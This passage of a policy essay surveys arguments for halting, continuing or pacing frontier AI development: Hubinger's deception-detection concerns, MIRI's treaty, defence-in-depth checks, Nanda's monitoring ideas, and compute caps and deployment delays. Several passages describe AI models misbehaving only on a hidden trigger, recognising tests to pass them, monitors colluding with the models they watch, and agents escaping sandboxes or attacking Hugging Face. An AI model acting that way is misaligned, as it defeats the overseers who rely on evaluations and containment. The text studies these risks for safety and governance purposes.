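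Testers may also be unable to stage the situation that matters most, a real chance for the model to seize power. Hubinger calls such cases "RSA-2048-style problems", after a 617-digit number whose factors code-breakers were challenged to find. A model that misbehaved only when it saw those factors would pass every test run by people who couldn't supply them.

Hubinger thought checking a finished model for deception could be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive, because the checker has to outwit a capable adversary. He feared the industry would settle on outside auditors who tested behaviour without seeing the model's internals or its checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training. If passing those tests were enough for a model to be considered safe, companies would have little reason to do the harder work.

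He proposed that developers continue running behavioural evaluations but also be required to show that they understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The more capable the evaluations showed a model to be, the more understanding its developer would have to demonstrate. The standard would have to cover the worst cases, because a developer could explain a model's average behaviour and still miss a rare but damaging failure.

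Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding, and he found fault with each existing technique he considered:

- In causal scrubbing, researchers say which parts of a network produce a behaviour, then replace the activity in the other parts and see whether the behaviour survives. Someone who says that the whole network matters will always pass.
- An auditing game, like the two-team contest in Grosse's interpretability sketch, measures the researchers' tools. It says little about how well anyone understands a particular new model.
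- A developer could try to predict how its model will behave on new tasks. But it could do that by training a second, similar model and watching it, which adds no understanding at all.

In a later comment he suggested an easier requirement, at least if AI progress was slow enough. Developers would have to explain exactly why each past failure had happened. He thought a developer who could do this every time might understand enough to prevent a catastrophe, though he recognised that at some point a failure might be unrecoverable.

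In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. In a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He did not call for a halt in the post.

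### What kind of understanding

Hubinger said in March 2023 that he was not asking for a standard based on interpretability. A developer could use interpretability, but could also explain why the training process should produce a model with acceptable aims. In July, he wrote in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that judging alignment would probably require "mechanistic, understanding-based evaluations", which sounds closer to looking inside the model.

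Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They object that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a choice, or adjust its parameters by hand to give it a particular goal. Perfect interpretability would solve the first problem but might not solve the second. A developer who found bad aims in a model would know not to release it, but might still not know how to train a better one. That would require a theory of how training produces aims.

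*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's overall view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues therefore drafted a treaty, published in November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used, measured in FLOP:

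| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

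The treaty would also ban some research, though its drafters call such a ban "normally a bad idea". They include it because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would cut the computing power needed a hundredfold. A run just under the lower limit, which nobody would be monitoring, could then produce a model as capable as one at the upper limit today. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch secret work. Against violators, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

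Unlike the companies' pause rules, the halt Scher and colleagues propose doesn't wait for a model to cross a capability threshold. They want to stop earlier because once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as further training. Their draft concentrates on training, so it may already be too narrow by its own reasoning if Astra's cyber abilities are as dangerous as OpenAI's "Critical" level implies.

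They leave the exact conditions for resuming open, but suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The halt could last decades. The drafters think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They don't want to shorten the halt by handing alignment research to AI systems, which might be misaligned or not good enough at it.

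They acknowledge serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and powers that a government could abuse. They also say the political will for the treaty does not exist.

A single company must still decide what to do in the meantime. Ralston asks everyone building frontier AI to stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) supports a global pause but rejects the idea that careful companies must stop whether or not their rivals do. If a global pause can't be achieved, he would rather careful companies used their lead at the last moment, when they could study alignment on models close to superintelligence. A person can accept all five premises and still reject a unilateral halt if its only effect would be that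 a less careful developer built the same thing.

### Which mistake costs more

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But people can usually turn down a plane or a drug without losing much, so the comparison is fair only if stopping AI would also sacrifice little relative to the danger. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that it would. She calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it, and adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow development by accident, which is the less serious mistake.

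Her conclusion doesn't require a high estimate of the danger. Let p be the chance that continuing causes a catastrophe that stopping would have prevented, C the cost of that catastrophe and D the cost of a stop that turns out to be needless. Stopping is the better bet when

p × C > (1 − p) × D.

Let p be the probability that stopping would prevent a catastrophe. If p is 10%, stopping is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as a needless delay. If p is 1%, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad, which human extinction plausibly is if the delay lasts a few years. But if the world stopped, learned nothing and then built the same system, p would be close to zero however dangerous the system was.

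The calculation also changes if the stop becomes permanent. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. But wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that much of AI's recent growth came from rising investment, and that this momentum will be hard to restore once it is gone. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

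If that value judgement is right, even a modest chance of a permanent stop could outweigh the reduction in risk. The point about investment is weaker support for the idea that a stop could be permanent, because wolajacy expects computer hardware to keep improving in the long run, which suggests a slow restart more than no restart. Grace's argument is more convincing about a pause of a few years than about a treaty designed to last decades, with institutions to keep it in force.

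### Whether anyone could meet the standard

Critics object that nobody will ever fully understand a frontier model, so "until we understand it" means "never". Some people on this side accept that possibility. Alexander describes a version of a global pause that its supporters "fortify" so that it can last indefinitely. Before GPT-5's release, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that real solutions might never come, because any safeguard would be only probabilistic and a superintelligence would exploit the smallest hole. That reasoning supports a permanent ban, but Hunt asked only for a pause during a collective debate. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are "good enough".

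Others name conditions that people might meet. Ralston asks for clear evidence of safety. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' parameters and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology halfway through a period of runaway progress, and the labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Security engineers can work towards that standard without knowing anything about a model's aims. But meeting it would only preserve the option to stop later, and Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

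MIRI's conditions can also be met, in that a research field can build a track record and its members can come to agree. But during a halt, researchers would build that record on models weak enough to be permitted, while Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. Success on the weaker models would be evidence about the stronger ones only if researchers had good reason to think their methods would carry over.

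## The case for continuing on several kinds of partial evidence

MIRI's drafters want a mature science of alignment before anyone resumes development. Others accept that nobody fully understands a frontier model, and doubt that anybody soon will, but think a developer can learn enough to continue. The developer can test the model's behaviour, read its chain of thought, run probes on its activations and restrict what it can access. Any of these measures can fail, but if they fail in different cases, one can catch a dangerous fault that another misses. Anthropic reasoned this way in its August 2026 Risk Report, when it combined four incomplete reasons for thinking its models had no severe hidden misalignment.

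This approach is usually called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety researchers have increasingly adopted it because they concede that no single technique guarantees safety. Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques fail independently or under the same conditions.

### What three imperfect checks add up to

Suppose a developer runs three checks on a model, and each misses 20% of serious faults. If the errors are independent, a fault that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the next. The chance that it escapes all three is then

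0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. If all three checks miss the same faults, the second and third add nothing and the figure stays at 20%. That is 25 times as high, although each check on its own is exactly as good as before.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of faults are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested. Each check independently misses about 16% of the remaining faults, so it still misses 20% overall. Together, the three checks miss about 5.4% of faults, nearly all because of the shared blind spot. A fourth check with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 5.1%, and no number of such checks could get it below 5%.

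The value of a clean result also depends on how common faults were before the checks. The last column of this table assumes that one model in ten has a serious fault and that the checks never raise a false alarm.

| How the checks fail | Faults that all three miss | Chance that a model with three clean results is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| With a shared 5% blind spot | 5.4% | about 1 in 170 |
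| On the same faults | 20% | about 1 in 46 |

All these inputs are invented, but they show why a developer who wants to continue should worry more about what its checks have in common than about adding new ones.

### Whether the checks fail together

The assumption that checks fail independently is most plausible when faults are accidental. A misaligned model that wanted to pass would try to get past every check, and the same skill might work on all of them. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, says models are becoming so aware of their situation that further experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human constraints. If that is right, honeypots, automated audits and staged opportunities for sabotage could all fail for the same reason.

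The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises another possible common cause in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. She points out that if AI systems are systematically misaligned, they may coordinate to undermine human control. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and a monitor that is misaligned in the same way as the model it watches is not an independent check.

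Probes and behavioural tests may also be somewhat independent. Companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so a model's words may become a poor guide to its aims. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, suggested that the internals of commercial models might therefore be much more faithful than their outputs. The two methods would then tend to miss different faults, at least until developers began training models to satisfy the probes as well.

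Barriers outside the model are more plausibly independent. A block on internet access works the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. But it fails if the model can get around it, and Astra has already broken out of a hardened browser.

To measure how far the checks overlap, a developer would need to run them on many models with serious hidden faults and count how many faults escaped each combination of checks. It can plant faults, but these may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves. For now, developers have to rely largely on judgement to decide how independent the checks are.

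### Nanda's portfolio

Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. This view is appealing because faking internal computation would be much harder for a deceptive model than faking answers.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda explained why he had changed his mind. He did not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He loosely defined "highly reliable" as about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought his old argument had judged the flaws of behavioural tests more strictly than those of interpretability, whose tools introduce errors of their own.

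One of Nanda's reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a model, but to show that there is none, they have to know that they haven't missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model for that, or 99%, or 99.99%. A reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

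Nanda's most general reason would also apply outside AI. He thinks people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. But he is less sure of his forecast than this may suggest, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer because it can add a "de-correlated signal", which is what the calculation above calls for. His other suggestions include:

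- having a second model read the chain of thought for signs of bad intent
- editing the chain of thought so that the model believes it has already concluded that it is not in a test
- putting the same question to many copies of a model that cannot confer, and looking for inconsistencies
- setting honeypots.

The editing trick is particularly useful because it targets what the other behavioural tests may all miss. It won't help if the model notices the edit.

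This is a case for using every available check, but Nanda doesn't conclude that the checks together would make superintelligence safe. He sees three options for superintelligence: don't build it, rely on weaker AI systems to find better methods, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". He is more hopeful about the powerful systems that would come before it, which should be easier to evaluate and control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, he said that getting the early stages right could make people "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them. His argument therefore supports continuing with a model that has just crossed a threshold only if its developer can tell that it is still one of these earlier systems.

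### Safety outside the model

Most of Nanda's checks are ways to learn something about the model. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that most safety questions can't be answered until somebody specifies where and how people will use the model. The text of a phishing email, for example, may be quite ordinary. The harm is in the web page or file that the email tricks the reader into opening, which the model writing the email has no access to. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

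Even a complete account of a model's internals might not show whether releasing it was safe, since a marketing department and a thief can use the same computation. A capability score might not be enough either, because the danger from a model's hacking skill depends on who can use the model, what systems it can reach and how quickly defenders repair the flaws it finds.

The 2024 essay was mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument applied less strongly to other failures. Misalignment is harder to fit into the argument because a misaligned model may try to change the setting in which it runs, for example by escaping. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should not let safety depend on that being difficult. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Kapoor wrote that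 people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of this in response to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra investment is more likely to be effective in control than in alignment. But they say that control of AI agents is not a solved problem, and that it will keep pace with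 the agents' abilities only if companies invest enough in it.

Critics object that safety still depends partly on the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejecting the claim that control without alignment is enough.

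The critics' position is strongest for models that work inside AI companies. The setting there includes the software and monitors that contain the model, and a capable enough model might be able to tamper with them. If it can, the safety of the setting depends partly on the model's aims. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing for a model that only answers the public's questions.

Narayanan doesn't entirely rule out a pause. Cotra asked him to imagine a randomised trial in which AI talked high school students through making smallpox. He would still prefer to control the materials and the sellers. But he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers, which it could do only if freely available models were less capable.

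### Amodei on stopping

Amodei runs a company that continues on partial evidence, and he has also written some of the strongest warnings about doing so. In his April 2025 essay, he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work. He meant systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

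But in the same essay he wrote that interpretability was "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". He wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could then use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that AI capabilities were advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress, but not for a halt to training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that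 safe development was not possible. He accepted that the risks would never be zero, but thought the right choices could make them "very small". He said the risk depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model, how carefully they train it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

These statements are consistent. A developer with a few working probes is not "totally ignorant", and Amodei did not say in 2025 that ignorance should lead to a halt. But his emphasis has changed. In 2025 he bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, though he thought powerful systems might arrive sooner. By November 2026 he was writing that AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. Such a scan did not yet exist. He still considers looking inside models important, but now as one safeguard among several. He does not make a particular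 level of understanding a condition for continuing in either essay.

The claim that stopping is infeasible is also separate from the claim that it is undesirable. Stopping AI development worldwide may be infeasible, but one company can stop, as Amodei assumed when he promised to do so if safe AI proved impossible. Anthropic's decision to continue therefore depends mostly on whether stopping would be undesirable, and especially on Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely.

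### Careful work and unsolved science

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this belief the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". According to the theory, companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level by doing their work very well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers the standard Anthropic is setting for the industry "woefully inadequate".

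The objection is serious if alignment is an unsolved scientific problem, because care helps people apply a method that works but can't make up for the lack of one. A careful surgeon in 1840 could still lose patients to infection, because surgeons did not yet know about germs. People inside the companies, including Hubinger, say alignment is in a similar state. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

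The best reply starts from Mowshowitz's concession that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. A company deciding about its next model needs good reason to think that its safeguards will hold for a model somewhat stronger than the last one, not a method that would work on superintelligence. Poor operations are also a source of danger, if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

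Careful choices can also include doing the missing science, and Amodei wants a slower pace partly to allow time for it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that serious work on making AI safe is worthwhile even for people who expect alignment to be difficult. He particularly wants safe AI systems that can do alignment research. He also supports significant efforts to restrain AI capabilities alongside this work.

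This reply justifies continuing one step at a time if the steps are small and the company would notice when its safeguards stopped working, but neither condition is certain. Amodei himself worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His promise to stop applies if Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, but does not cover the possibility that safe AI can be built and nobody yet knows how.

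## The case for limiting the pace without judging each model

A company that continues one step at a time has to judge at each step whether its next model is safe enough, and one that stops until it understands its model has to make much the same judgement before it starts again. A third group thinks nobody can yet make this judgement well enough to base a rule on it. They would set limits that an auditor can check by counting, such as a cap on the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, or a minimum number of days before a new model may help build the next one.

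These are forms of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing, but they didn't say what those should be. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knows what the word means in practice, and that calling for pacing is much easier than defending any of its flawed mechanisms. Many of the concrete proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that rejected the idea of control without alignment.

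### Westover's argument

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, Alek Westover (2026) argues that a rule based on safety cases would probably fail to stop dangerous models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Under such a rule, a company would have to argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

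His main reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to let work continue. Westover expects the auditors to give in, and companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also let auditors favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

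Westover would object to the plan even if judging each model were easy. Suppose a company had a magic box that showed whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. Even if the company always acted on the result, it might still build a dangerous model, or invent the methods for building one, and spies could steal either. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

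A late stop also makes diplomacy harder. Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous, whereas slowing down now is convincing because it requires a sacrifice. If the stop comes unexpectedly, there may also be too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

Westover concedes that a safety-case rule could also cause too long a pause, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits. He predicts that auditors will approve too much, but the same rule could lead to either error, depending on the auditor. If no compelling safety case is possible, a strict auditor could never approve anything, and a lenient one would have no clear standard for what to reject.

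The prediction that auditors will give way is less certain, since few such auditors exist yet. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had proposed, as its best guess at the ideal system, a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 1% per company per month. The group already thought this would be difficult to run well, and Westover gives that difficulty more weight in his post. He still wants governments to assess risk and researchers to turn risk assessment into a science, but he doesn't want to wait for that science before slowing down.

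### Capping research and checking the records

An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, protecting and studying its models, and capability research. Capability research includes training stronger models, running experiments, preparing data and operating the AI agents that help with these tasks. A compute cap limits the share of the company's computing power that may go to capability research.

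Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for customers. After pacing, capability research gets 19% and customers get 51%, so the company can still earn money from its chips. It also uses more computing power for safety research and monitoring for misuse.

The cap works only if outsiders can check it, so Larsen and Dean also propose audited disclosures:

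1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
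4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The AI Futures Project's earlier version set minimum shares instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research share, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. The company could still use that share to improve its models, but it would supply all the computing power and its competitors would share the benefit. The drawback is that the company might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them.

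### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period, or deployment lag, limits which models a company may use for research, but not its computing power. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Westover suggested six months as a stopgap. In his November essay, Amodei proposed starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency extend the wait substantially.

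annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how this could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact parameters. For a set number of days after that, the company may use that version of the model only for safety testing, though it may continue training it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage.

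During the waiting period, the company does its research with an older model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with today's best model as with the best model of six months ago, and that models improve steadily. A company restricted to a two-month-old model would then work at about 79% of full speed. If the doubling took only two months, the company would work at 50%. The same waiting period therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which is when its supporters most want to slow it down. Waiting also delays when a new model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

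elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow progress at once, and the waiting period would matter more later.

### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary measures, including these:

- Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
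- It had moved more than 100 technical employees from work on training and running models to alignment and other safety projects, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported.
- It would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, a measure described by Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei presented this as an experiment.

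The pause did not affect models already on sale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The six weeks were mainly for protecting the model's parameters from theft and improving its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

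One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and would be spending the time on their later training anyway. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell, but audited records of Anthropic's computing power would help.

The 14-day wait is a fixed limit of the kind Westover prefers, but the training delay ends when Anthropic judges that its own work has progressed enough.

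### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure using its own model of how AI might speed up AI research. The figures for waiting periods and the training delay come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the figure for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve their own successors.

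| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
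| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and he calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every small improvement. He also thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean describe their figure as rough and have little confidence in any single detail of their proposal. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use that year to set up something more durable.

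The six-week delay sets capabilities back by only an estimated two or three days because research continues while the training run waits. By January, Anthropic should have better methods than in November, so the model it trains then can be stronger. Lifland (2026) calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He warns that it can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, and that spies could steal the methods in the meantime. The estimate counts only lost capability growth, so the delay may be worth more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its models against theft.

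Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same model to superintelligence, a more distant milestone. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. This agrees with Lifland's picture but doesn't independently support it, because any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

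The ranking of the measures is more credible than the number of days. A cap removes most of the resources for capability research, a waiting period makes research somewhat less efficient, and a delay to one training run does not affect most of the research.

### A fixed limit ignores how safe a model is

Under a cap, a company that had made its models much safer would face the same limit as a careless rival. A company that caught its model trying to give its successor bad aims could keep using the model, as long as research stayed below 15%. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down would probably help in that case, but admits that withdrawing the model until good safeguards are in place would be better. It also admits that a fixed share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when time is less valuable.

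The economist Li Gan argues more generally in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) that fixed shares of computing power determine when each level of capability arrives but leave the risk uncertain. Capping the risk instead leaves the delay uncertain and requires someone to measure the risk, which is the judgement Westover distrusts.

Gan also distinguishes the danger of each month a model runs from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months. Unless people use the extra time to make the models safer, each advance is as dangerous as before and each dangerous model runs for longer. A second paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research without changing capability research. This cut the modeled chance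 of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slowed capability research. The result depends on how productive safety research is, but it suggests that where computing power goes may matter more than the slowdown.

### Harmless research, hidden chips and cheap ideas

A cap would also restrict work that endangers nobody. Larsen and Dean define capability research as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This broad definition closes loopholes, but some useful safety research would have to compete with other research for the limited amount the cap allows.

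Even so, the boundary is hard to draw. In a longer version under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for ways around it. A company could misclassify research or run it on another firm's chips. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

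A waiting period needs similar checks. Auditors would have to make sure that no new model was doing research on chips they couldn't see, and that customers weren't using one for research and passing the results back. For this reason, Lifland considers audited records necessary for nearly every kind of pacing short of switching off the chips.

SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, shows how easily details can weaken such rules. It combines a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027, though the strictness of each is not yet specified. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but object that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. As methods improve, a new model below that threshold could outperform an older one above it, and companies could use the new model for research without waiting. Independent checks on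 how companies use their computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

Computing power may also be a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that some kinds of training improve a model far more than others for the same number of operations, and that a model's abilities also depend on the tools people give it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100 chips. A frontier company limited to 15% of its chips would still have far more than eight.

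But Barnett counted only the computing power used in published experiments, leaving out earlier failed attempts and the companies' secret methods. The computing power behind the more compute-intensive improvements was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that a cap could have a larger effect, because in its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, but supporters of pacing fear that it can. Caps would therefore probably slow progress, but the one-year estimate is less certain.

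American caps would not apply to China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can limit its pace without falling behind because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. However, the American company would lose that advantage if a cap limited research to as little as 15% of its computing power. If its research share fell from 64% to 15%, it would keep 23% of its research computing power, while a Chinese rival that still used 64% of its own computing power for research would have 29% as much as the American company had before the cut.

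### Rules that keep a trigger

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants to avoid a slowdown that could prove unnecessary. In its August 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP says that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. Fully automated research might cause a dramatic acceleration or just continue the present trend.

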